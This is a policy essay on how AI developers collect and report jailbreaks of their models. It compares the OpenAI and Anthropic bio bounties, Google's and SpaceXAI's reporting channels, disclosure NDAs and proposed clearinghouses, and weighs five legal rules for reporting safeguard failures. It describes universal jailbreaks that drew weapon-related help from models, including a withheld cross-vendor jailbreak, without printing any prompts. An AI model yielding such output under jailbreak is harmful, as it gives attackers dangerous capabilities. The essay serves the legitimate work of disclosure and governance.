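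A jailbreak version of the KEV catalogue would have less evidence to draw on. When attackers exploit a router, traces may appear on customers' networks and security firms' honeypots, whereas most of the evidence that someone has exploited a jailbreak is in the developer's logs. Outsiders would therefore find it much harder to catch a developer that had failed to report exploitation. That weakens the case for waiting until there is reliable evidence of an attack, because the developer that would have to report the evidence may be the only one able to see it.

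The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a rule that would not transfer to frontier AI models. A router maker can comply by fixing reported vulnerabilities before shipping the next batch. If Vassilev's proof is right, and no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, a frontier developer always knows that some jailbreak exists, even if nobody has found it. Applied literally, the rule might keep every frontier model off the market.

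Collecting unfixed jailbreaks in one place is at least as dangerous as collecting unfixed software flaws. A thief may need considerable skill to turn a description of a software flaw into a working attack, but could paste a stolen prompt straight into a chat window. This is a strong reason not to send prompts to an authority, but a much weaker objection to sending a notice that gives the model, the date and the general kind of harm, similar to the limited information ENISA receives in exceptional cases.

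The argument about penalties also applies to AI, because developers depend on their own staff and outsiders to look for jailbreaks. The concern that companies will withhold what they learn applies too. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because the records could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A router manufacturer might be tempted in the same way, but the researcher could publish the flaw once the embargo ended.

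## How AI developers receive reports of jailbreaks

How someone can report a jailbreak depends on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak allows. The company may offer a programme that pays for reports, an unpaid programme, an email address, or only the feedback button under the model's answer. The programmes that pay the most are for biology, and they also require the strictest secrecy.

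### The biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological threats. Researchers apply, and those the company selects sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which requires them to keep what they learn secret.

Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a test version of the company's latest model, which has the same classifiers the public faces. They look for a single method that reliably gets the model to answer the questions in detail. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new method, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which it judges at its sole discretion using an internal rubric.

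To win OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, an entrant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The first to do so would get $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the programme would become ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

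A jailbreak that got excellent answers to four of the five questions would fail OpenAI's test but might still earn a good sum on Anthropic's sliding scale. OpenAI's rule shows whether a method gets past refusals and moderation together, while Anthropic's rubric is a better measure of how much the answers would help someone. An official deciding whether a failure was critical would want to know both.

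OpenAI and Anthropic have moved away from short campaigns such as OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, which took applications for three weeks in 2025. A standing programme suits a released model better, because any change to a classifier can open a new gap. Rewards have also risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024) and up to $25,000 in a later test of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

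Participants must agree to confidentiality to be eligible for the money. Those in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or anything about the questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5, an NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

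### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently. In the summer of 2026, alongside its draft severity scale, it launched a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, write that the programme is unpaid and that anyone can submit without an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

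These terms resemble the coordinated disclosure that software companies practise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure led Anthropic to adopt them, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak and the company needed to show that it could handle such reports. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but there is also a legitimate reason to be more secretive about biology, where publishing a method gives defenders little they can use.

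That reason applies to the prompts and the answers, but it doesn't explain why a researcher may not say, a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak and that Anthropic took six weeks to close it. Such a statement would help nobody make a toxin, and officials and customers could learn something from it about how well the safeguards had worked.

### Programmes that leave jailbreaks out

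Most companies' vulnerability programmes do not accept jailbreaks. Google started a reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads). Google said a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). The company pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or data, and wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products.

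Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or choose an option for a harmful action, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form covers unlawful content, but Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method. This is a serious defect when the jailbreak is universal, because Google could block the one answer a user reported and leave the method working on every other question.

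Google's position has some merit. A reward programme needs a fairly quick way to decide whether a report is valid, and Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that instructions in ordinary language make a "bug" harder to define. Paying for every jailbreak would also be expensive, since FAR.AI's expert tester alone found 231 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

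Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws makes a single payment for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, a rule that would deal with much of this. The rule would be harder to apply to jailbreaks, because finders and developers could disagree about which ones share a cause. Google could also accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber. Google objects to a reward programme, and that objection doesn't apply to a monitored inbox.

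The bounty rules of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude "model issues" and direct people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper writes in AI Frontiers that he used the address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

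This is one person's account of one report. The company may have read the message and fixed the problem without telling him. But the only way for him or anyone else to find out whether the jailbreak still worked was to try it again.

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices. In summer 2026, it gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment, SpaceXAI a D-, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each. The grade can't depend much on jailbreak reporting, since Google scored the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for reports of jailbreaks.

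FAR.AI's results match the differences in reporting channels more closely. Random search found universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of Google and Musk's company, but none in those of OpenAI and Anthropic. With only four companies, this is just suggestive, and the most likely explanation is that companies willing to spend money on safeguards will also spend it on bounties. Still, outsiders have the worst reporting channels for the models in which they would find the most jailbreaks.

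### Which programme takes which failure

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes, and someone who finds a flaw can easily report it to the wrong programme. When OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March, it included ways of evading a ban and ways of hijacking someone else's AI agent, provided the hijacking works at least half the time. Cases where people reach features or data beyond their permissions belong in a separate Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its private campaigns on particular harms.

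| What the finder has | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Universal biology jailbreak | Private bounty, NDA, up to $50,000 | Private bounty, NDA, up to $35,000 |
| Cyber jailbreak | Outside the public bounties' normal scope | Open programme for Fable 5, unpaid |
| Access beyond one's permissions | Security Bug Bounty | Security bounty |
| Way of evading a ban | Safety Bug Bounty | No specific route |

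OpenAI may make an exception and reward other flaws that open a direct path to "user harm" and have a discrete fix. A cyber jailbreak usually meets neither condition, because it endangers other companies' customers rather than OpenAI's users and seldom has a discrete fix.

The layers of a defence therefore have different reporting channels. Someone who bypassed a classifier and then evaded the resulting ban would have to split the report of a single attack between two programmes and hope that someone at the company connected the parts. OpenAI says its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, but this only helps if one of them receives the report.

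Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, and both its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and its 2026 security bounty give an address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a biology jailbreak safely. But Anthropic doesn't clearly offer people who email jailbreaks the treatment it promises people who report ordinary security flaws, which includes an acknowledgement within three business days.

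### Secrecy, self-grading and the fear of lawsuits

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both men have an interest in better terms, since they find jailbreaks themselves and FAR.AI is paid to test models, but this work also gives them first-hand knowledge of the reporting channels. The confidentiality required by the biology bounties has no end date, unlike a software embargo, and nothing clearly allows a participant to warn another developer or a government.

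Any reporting rule has to account for the confidentiality terms that researchers sign. The bounty hunter in the earlier example could in principle report her biological jailbreak to California's Office of Emergency Services, but if she had signed Anthropic's terms, she would first need the company's express consent. A court might well refuse to enforce the contract against someone who had warned a public authority about a weapon, but she would be taking a legal risk if she reported without consent.

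Anthropic faced a related complaint in May 2026 about the partners who use its restricted Mythos model to look for software flaws. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that nobody "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). He was talking about software flaws, but the principle applies just as well to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

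Some capable people may avoid bounty programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News, where most comments were critical. Users objected that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many good testers a company has lost. But according to the article, many jailbreakers instead post their findings on X, where criminals can read them before the developer acts.

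The second complaint is that companies judge the severity of reports about their own models. They like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to underrate a submission that shows otherwise. Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, which has contracts with the labs and personal contacts there, finds that the labs listen but dispute how severe a problem is, decide for themselves when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

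Researchers who report jailbreaks also have incentives. One who stands to earn $35,000 or a lot of attention will tend to see a universal jailbreak where a more detached reader would see a single prompt that happened to work. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a researcher publicly claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safety controls, and that Anthropic replied within days that the technique did not bypass its classifiers. That dispute was public, but if the researcher had been in the biology bounty, the NDA would have kept both the claim and the rejection private.

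The third complaint is more speculative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies have a reason to leave reports unanswered, because a record of known risks could help someone sue them. As evidence that developers are concerned about liability, they note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic opposed the bill throughout.

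That shows OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but OpenAI is a poor example of a company that avoids hearing about jailbreaks, because it runs one of the few channels for reporting them. Ignoring reports is also a bad legal strategy, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a jury would probably think worse of a company that received detailed evidence and did nothing than of one that tried to fix the problem. Fear of liability might explain why lawyers advise against starting a programme, but it explains much less well why a company with a safety inbox would fail to act on a chemical-weapons report sent there. Understaffing is an equally good explanation for that.

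### Legal protection for testers

Software companies often promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, which is known as a safe harbour. Anthropic's disclosure policy includes one, on the condition that testers take no more data than they need to prove a flaw, make no threats and do not demand payment. The policy covers technical flaws in the company's websites and applications and excludes "adversarial testing of our models", although it also asks people to email jailbreaks to the company.

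A researcher who accepts that invitation has probably broken the usage rules to find the jailbreak, and can't be sure the safe harbour covers her. Suing her for sending what it had asked for would make Anthropic look bad, so she is more likely to have her account banned through its monitoring before she has finished. The safe harbour wouldn't prevent a ban even if it applied, because it only concerns legal action.

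*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote with specialists in software security, machine learning and law, proposes that developers of general-purpose AI open disclosure programmes for flaws of all kinds, with a safe harbour for people who report through them. It also proposes a standard form for flaw reports, rules of engagement for testers, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

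The rules of engagement make the safe harbour workable. A developer can't tell whether someone asking about toxins is a researcher or a poisoner, but it can check what that person did. The rules could require researchers to stop once they have enough answers to show that the jailbreak works, keep those answers private, and report within a few days. A poisoner could later claim to have been doing research, but he would have no report to support the claim. If he did send one to get the protection, the developer would at least learn about the gap in its safeguards.

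A safe harbour from one company protects a tester only from action by that company. To check whether a jailbreak also works on three other developers' models, the tester has to break the terms of service of all three.

### Clearinghouses and sharing between companies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would start with changes each developer could make alone. They say an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers. It should still let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and let them describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also say developers should publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. They also want programmes that run all year and cover a wide range of harms. The two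 biology bounties already run all year, but each covers only a narrow range.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse to which a researcher would send a single report. Its staff would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a rubric built with developers' input, and tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix it. The researcher could then publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

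Those figures might be the most valuable part, because nobody can now compare how quickly developers respond. But a clearinghouse funded by the labs may hesitate to embarrass them, and its store of working prompts would attract thieves. The identity checks would also deter jailbreakers who work under pseudonyms, including some who now post on X.

In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the process CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. According to AI Frontiers, the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC has arranged joint fixes before, but it would need outside specialists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate enough to be dangerous.

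The companies also have a private arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a February 2026 update on the sharing of "threats and vulnerabilities". Meta joined the Forum in 2024, so it could in principle learn from a competitor about a jailbreak that would have been rejected under its own vulnerability programme.

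Sharing reports through the Forum is probably the fastest route between members, because engineers at two companies can compare notes without being held back by an outsider's NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish figures on how much members use it. Someone who finds a jailbreak can't rely on this route, because she doesn't know whether the company she told has passed her report on, and developers outside the Forum wouldn't receive it.

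A US executive order of 2 June 2026 also provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. It would help someone who finds a jailbreak only if it accepted reports of flaws in a model's behaviour as well as flaws in code. Google, Meta and others make the same distinction when they exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes.

### One jailbreak, several companies

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to be withholding a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. The claim is unproven and hard to test, since proving it would mean handing over the method. It is useful here mainly because it raises a problem that any honest finder of a jailbreak could face.

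Suppose a researcher has one method that gets accurate help with biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Anthropic's disclosure policy advises people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately. To follow that advice, she would submit two bounty applications, use a feedback button and send an email.

The order of her reports could matter a great deal. If she joins Anthropic's bounty first and submits the jailbreak there, the NDA may forbid her to tell the other three companies. In its disclosure policy, by contrast, Anthropic states that it will "never attempt to restrict" reports about other organisations' services, but that policy excludes the testing of models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position under the bounties legally ambiguous. In theory, the jailbreak could earn her up to $85,000 from the two companies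 together. To be sure she is free to warn Google and SpaceXAI, she would have to write to them before signing anything, or give up the money.

Telling one company first can also put the others at risk. Once Anthropic changes its classifiers, attackers may notice what has stopped working and try it on the other developers' models before those developers know there is anything to fix. Notifying all of them at once avoids this. For now, her best course is probably to email all four on the same day, describing the problem in general terms, and to send the full prompt only to those who reply. She would also send a report to CERT/CC, so that someone else has a record of who knew and when. She might reasonably tell a government institute too, since Anthropic's promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks doesn't bind the other three.

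No one involved knows enough to say whether an incident has happened. The researcher knows that the method works on four models, but not who else has used it. Each developer can search only its own logs, if it still has them. A coordinator knows who received the report. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI search and find no misuse, Google receives only a thumbs-down that doesn't describe the method, and SpaceXAI sends an automated reply. "No known harmful use" would then be true, even though two of the four companies had never looked for the jailbreak.

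A clearinghouse could collect answers from each developer about whether it had reproduced the jailbreak, how far back its logs went, and whether anyone other than the finder had used the method. It could do this without seeing any user's conversations, but it could not force developers to reply.

Even that arrangement would not work for the jailbreak Pliny claims to have found, because Pliny has withheld the method. Withholding it keeps it from criminals who haven't found it themselves, but it also means the developers don't know what to look for. If the claim is true, several models have a gap that their developers can't close, and if it is false, the developers can't disprove it.

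## Should discovered failures be reportable? The arguments and five possible rules

A developer that learns of a jailbreak usually decides alone whether to tell the government. Lawmakers could require developers to report jailbreaks, with or without the deadlines and penalties that apply to incident reports.

### The case for a duty to report

The argument for a duty has four premises:

- The developer justified releasing the model by pointing to its safeguards.
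- A severe bypass undermines that justification.
- An authority can help prevent harm only if somebody tells it before the harm happens.
- Developers have reasons to stay silent.

Fable 5 fits the claim about release unusually well. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the safeguards the model launched with keep it from offering attackers unique offensive capabilities, and without them the public would in effect have Mythos 5.

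But Anthropic claimed only that its layers of defence together made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use, and one bypass is consistent with that. On the night of the shutdown, it wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The premise is also weaker for less capable models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its highest level of cyber risk because it lacked certain capabilities, so part of the case for releasing Sol would hold even if every safeguard failed.

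In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no threat to national security in public use. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically trained person who is not a hacker to find and exploit software flaws. Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, and developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one.

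Suppose the developer in the earlier example had claimed that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. The bounty hunter's transcript would weaken that claim as soon as she sent it, whether or not a poisoner had ever seen the same answers. Ortega's example is an easier case, in which a malicious user is already getting the model's help with an attack on an electricity substation, but his definition doesn't require a malicious user.

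He also has a good precedent from nuclear power. In 2024, a utility in Connecticut notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment facility, which helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours. The utility had to report the failure even though there was no sign that a meltdown was coming. That is close to having to report a gap in a classifier that nobody has exploited.

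The comparison is weaker in one respect. Engineers expect a containment facility to work all the time, so an eight-hour outage clearly departs from the plan, but developers expect classifiers to miss some misuse. A jailbreak weakens a developer's safety claim only if it is worse than the claim allowed for. Ortega acknowledges that this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

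Broad claims recreate the problem with New York's "critical failure", because almost any jailbreak weakens a broad claim a little, and Ortega doesn't say how much weakening is enough. His definition is still an improvement, because the developer would have to write down beforehand what it expected its safeguards to achieve. An official could later compare the failure with that document instead of arguing about whether it was "critical".

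The third premise depends on what an authority could do with a warning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) during the Fable 5 shutdown, gives the fullest answer. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process for reported jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each one, try it and its variants on other companies' models, judge its severity, and inform the rest of the government. If a jailbreak enabled many more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government could help likely targets strengthen their defences. For a biological jailbreak, officials might warn the suppliers of dangerous materials.

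All of this takes time, which is the reason for telling officials early. Hostile groups are also looking for jailbreaks. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports make it plausible that an attacker will find the same gap as a tester, but they don't show how often this happens.

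One objection to mandatory reporting is that the developer can often change a classifier before an official has read the notice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. An early warning achieves nothing if nobody in the receiving office can judge an answer about a pathogen. The first objection holds for a jailbreak of one company's model that the company fixes in a day. It fails when the fix takes weeks, or when the same method works on other companies' models, which the first developer cannot repair.

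The evidence that companies report less when they can choose comes mostly from other industries. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim review nine of them in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They cite research finding that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. One possible reason is that companies became more careful when they knew they would have to report breaches.

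Some of those laws exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, even though the encryption no longer protected anyone. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. A law that exempted "minor" jailbreaks without defining them would encourage the same kind of underreporting.

These studies concern cases where thieves had already stolen data. They show that reporting duties can change how companies behave, but not that a duty to report flaws that no one has exploited would do the same.

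The leading AI developers can also point out that they disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic revealed the failure of its biology classifiers itself and has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. But it chose when to reveal the failure, and the public read about it in August, four months after the gap had closed. A reporting duty would matter most for companies that have made no such promise, including those that don't reply when someone reports a jailbreak.

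### The case against

The figures strongly support the objection that developers find too many bypasses to report each one. FAR.AI's 697 successful combinations came from one team testing four models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad definition can produce so many reports that officials overlook the important ones. If the definition is vague, each company will interpret it in its own way and nobody will be able to compare the results.

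Legislators can reduce the number of reports a good deal. Gomez and colleagues note that European Union rules for financial firms require a bank to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A developer could combine jailbreaks in the same way. A severity threshold would remove most of the remaining reports.

A large number of reports is also less of a problem when nobody has to investigate each one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems, has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. Its staff look for patterns and warn the industry about hazards. The objection is therefore strongest against a duty to file a full incident report within 24 or 72 hours, and much weaker against short entries that officials can read in batches.

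Another objection is that every report spreads dangerous knowledge. A short notice without the prompt avoids most of this risk, but CNAS wants officials to reproduce the jailbreak, and they cannot do that from such a notice.

A two-step process would ease the conflict. The developer would first send the short notice. In the few most serious cases, a small team of government specialists would then test the jailbreak on the developer's own computers, so the prompt would never enter a government database. Ortega's proposal would already let the agency examine the model and relevant documents after an incident. Such visits take staff time on both sides, which is another reason to limit them to severe failures.

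The objection that a reporting duty penalises developers who look for failures is harder to answer. Suppose two developers have equally weak classifiers, but only one pays a hundred outsiders to attack its model, and it learns of forty serious weaknesses. If discovery triggers the duty to report, this more careful developer files forty reports and looks more dangerous than the other, which has found nothing to report.

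Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not report candidly. Aviation reduces this problem by separating the collection of reports from enforcement. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and does not regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions limited immunity from enforcement as a way to encourage people in aviation to report safety problems.

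A law could follow the same principle by protecting what a developer reports and penalising the developer for hiding a flaw or failing to fix one. It could also require a minimum amount of outside testing, so that a careless developer could not avoid reporting flaws by not looking for them.

This would help, but AI developers would remain more exposed than pilots. Thousands of pilots use ASRS, so removing the name from a report hides who wrote it. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and a competitor might be able to guess from a description of the flaw which of them had reported it. Copying the design of ASRS also doesn't guarantee success. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined an American railway scheme modelled on ASRS and also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Joining was voluntary, so the low participation is also an argument for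 making reports compulsory.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies would share less through its own exchange if taking part triggered a legal duty to report. Six companies use the exchange to share information about jailbreaks and other threats. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no figures. A law could apply the duty only to weaknesses that a developer had confirmed in its own model. A company would then take on no new obligation by warning its competitors, but a competitor that received the warning might be slower to test for the flaw, because confirming it would trigger the duty.

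Opponents also fear that the word "incident" encourages officials to overreact, and they can cite the Fable 5 shutdown. But the government acted on telephone calls in that case, without an incident report or a law that defined one. CNAS blames the lack of a settled process, which seems a better explanation than the word "incident". Officials who regularly received graded reports could have compared the Amazon finding with earlier ones.

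If a state announced a "critical safety incident" over a flaw that the developer had fixed the same afternoon, the label could still lead customers to think, reasonably, that something terrible had happened. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a report without calling the flaw an incident, since none of the four premises depends on that word.

### Near-miss reporting as a model

Several proposals would extend AI incident reporting to near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national policies, has six criteria for incident reporting, one of which is whether a country's rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase in which "AI incident" covers both harmful events and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that reporting near misses can be useful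 but thinks such reports generally belong in voluntary channels.

The case for collecting discovered failures is that harm is rare and near misses are common, so an organisation that studies only harm learns slowly. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents led to no harm and fewer than 1% to major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events.

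These figures support reporting discovered failures less directly than they seem to. Wei and Heim, like the AI Incident Database, separate incidents from issues, and a jailbreak known only to its finder is an issue, not a near miss. When a nurse almost gives the wrong drug, the near miss shows how ordinary work goes wrong, and the hospital can count how often that happens. A jailbreak instead shows what a skilled person can do on purpose, and the number found depends largely on how many people were trying.

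Wei and Heim do think issue reports can help people learn. Nuclear power and civilian aerospace seem to use the same systems for reports of issues and incidents. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems, because only experts and red-teamers may be able to discover some issues. They also warn that issue reports could overwhelm a system, especially if many are ordinary product complaints.

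A statute that includes near misses could still leave out serious cases. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria for international escalation to ten cases. They labelled one of them, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a near miss, but it did not meet the criteria.

### Five rules a legislature could choose

The arguments for and against a duty lead to different rules, depending on which of them a legislature finds persuasive. Here are five, with a short name for each:

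- **Harm rule:** the developer reports only completed misuse, when somebody has suffered actual harm.
- **Evidence rule:** the developer reports any safeguard failure that provides evidence of an increased risk of severe harm, as New York's abandoned clause would have required.
- **Exploitation rule:** the developer reports when someone other than a good-faith tester has used the failure, whether or not harm follows.
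- **Deadline rule:** the developer reports a severe failure if it has not fixed it within a set time, here assumed to be 30 days from receiving a usable report or finding the flaw itself.
- **Register rule:** the developer enters every distinct weakness it has confirmed in a confidential register, with a severity grade but no prompts. The authority publishes totals and does not call the entries incidents.

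The evidence and deadline rules both need a way to recognise severe failures. Anthropic's draft scale could provide one for cybersecurity. CNAS proposes four axes that could also work for biology: how many kinds of request the jailbreak unblocks, how dangerous the unblocked material is, how many people can obtain or reproduce the method, and how deep the jailbreak goes. Depth means whether it works for a single answer, a long conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Neither industry scale scores depth separately.

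The table applies the rules to six cases. Four are real, and the other two, the bounty finding and the cross-vendor jailbreak, are imaginary. The bounty finding is the universal jailbreak for biological weapons, which the developer fixes within days. The cross-vendor jailbreak works on four companies' models, and two of the companies do nothing about it.

| Case | Harm | Evidence | Exploitation | Deadline | Register |
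|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass | No | Probably not | No | No | Entry |
| GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks | No | Probably | No | Depends on what counts as fixed | Entry |
| Bounty finding fixed within days | No | Yes | No | No | Entry |
| Unfixed cross-vendor jailbreak | No | Yes, once confirmed | Unknown | Yes | Entry, once confirmed |
| Anthropic's inactive classifiers | No | Probably | No, on Anthropic's own search | Probably not | Entry |
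| Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview | No | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Entry |

The harm rule excludes all six cases because none is known to have harmed anyone. The register includes all six but requires the least of the authority, which need not act on an entry. The main disagreements are over the three rules in between.

### Where the rules disagree

In the Fable 5 case, the result under the evidence rule would depend on who measured the increase in risk. Anthropic would have cited its tests of weaker models and concluded that it had nothing to report, while officials worried about a Mythos-level model might have concluded the opposite. The rule would have to specify whether to judge the jailbreak's output or the model behind the safeguards.

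No rule in the table would have given officials a report from Anthropic by the evening Amazon called them. The model had been public for two days, and Amazon had the finding. A standing office like the one CNAS proposes would have been more useful, because Amazon could have sent its report there and the staff could have run the same requests through GPT-5.5 the next morning.

The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks show that the deadline rule is unclear about what counts as a fix, because AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had worked to fix. If blocking the reported prompt is enough, a developer could block one prompt after another for a year and never owe a report. If a fix must eliminate all similar jailbreaks, developers may never achieve one, and the duty to report would become permanent for every frontier model.

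A workable legal definition between those two could treat a jailbreak as fixed when the people who found it, or an independent tester, cannot get back in with about as much effort as the first jailbreak took. AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol, so a few days would be a fair length for a retest. Someone outside the company would have to run it, because otherwise the developer would be judging its own repair.

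The evidence rule looks worst when applied to the bounty finding. The developer paid for the search, fixed the flaw in days and checked its logs, but it would still have to file a report under the same rule as a company that ignored a warning for months. The report would be useful to the authority, since other developers' models might have the same weakness. But the authority would get the same information from a register entry, without a deadline measured in hours or a public notice that something had gone badly wrong.

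By contrast, the unfixed cross-vendor jailbreak is a strong case for the deadline rule. Under the exploitation rule, two of the four companies would have nothing to report because they had never looked for misuse. The evidence rule also depends on the developer confirming the jailbreak, which a company won't do if it never reads the message reporting it. The deadline rule can avoid this if the deadline is counted from when a usable report arrives, whether or not anyone at the company reads it.

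Even then, a company that had ignored the researcher might ignore the deadline too. She would therefore need a legal right to tell the authority herself, even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement to enter a bounty. The authority could then contact all four companies. This would also help because the two that had fixed their own models had no duty under the deadline rule to mention that the method might work elsewhere.

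A set deadline would replace the targets that developers now mostly choose for themselves. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are actively using to devastating effect on a power grid or banking system. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. It gives no deadline for less severe jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think their proposed clearinghouse could provide a basis for compulsory repair times. The 30-day deadline is a guess, because nobody has yet collected figures on how long repairs take.

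Anthropic's inactive classifiers are a difficult case for all three rules. The gap lasted eleven months, but a developer can't repair a failure it hasn't noticed, so a time limit that starts at discovery would probably never have expired. Applying the exploitation rule would depend on Anthropic's search of its own transcripts. Under the evidence rule, Anthropic could cite the search's reassuring conclusion, while an official could cite the higher risk rating in the same document.

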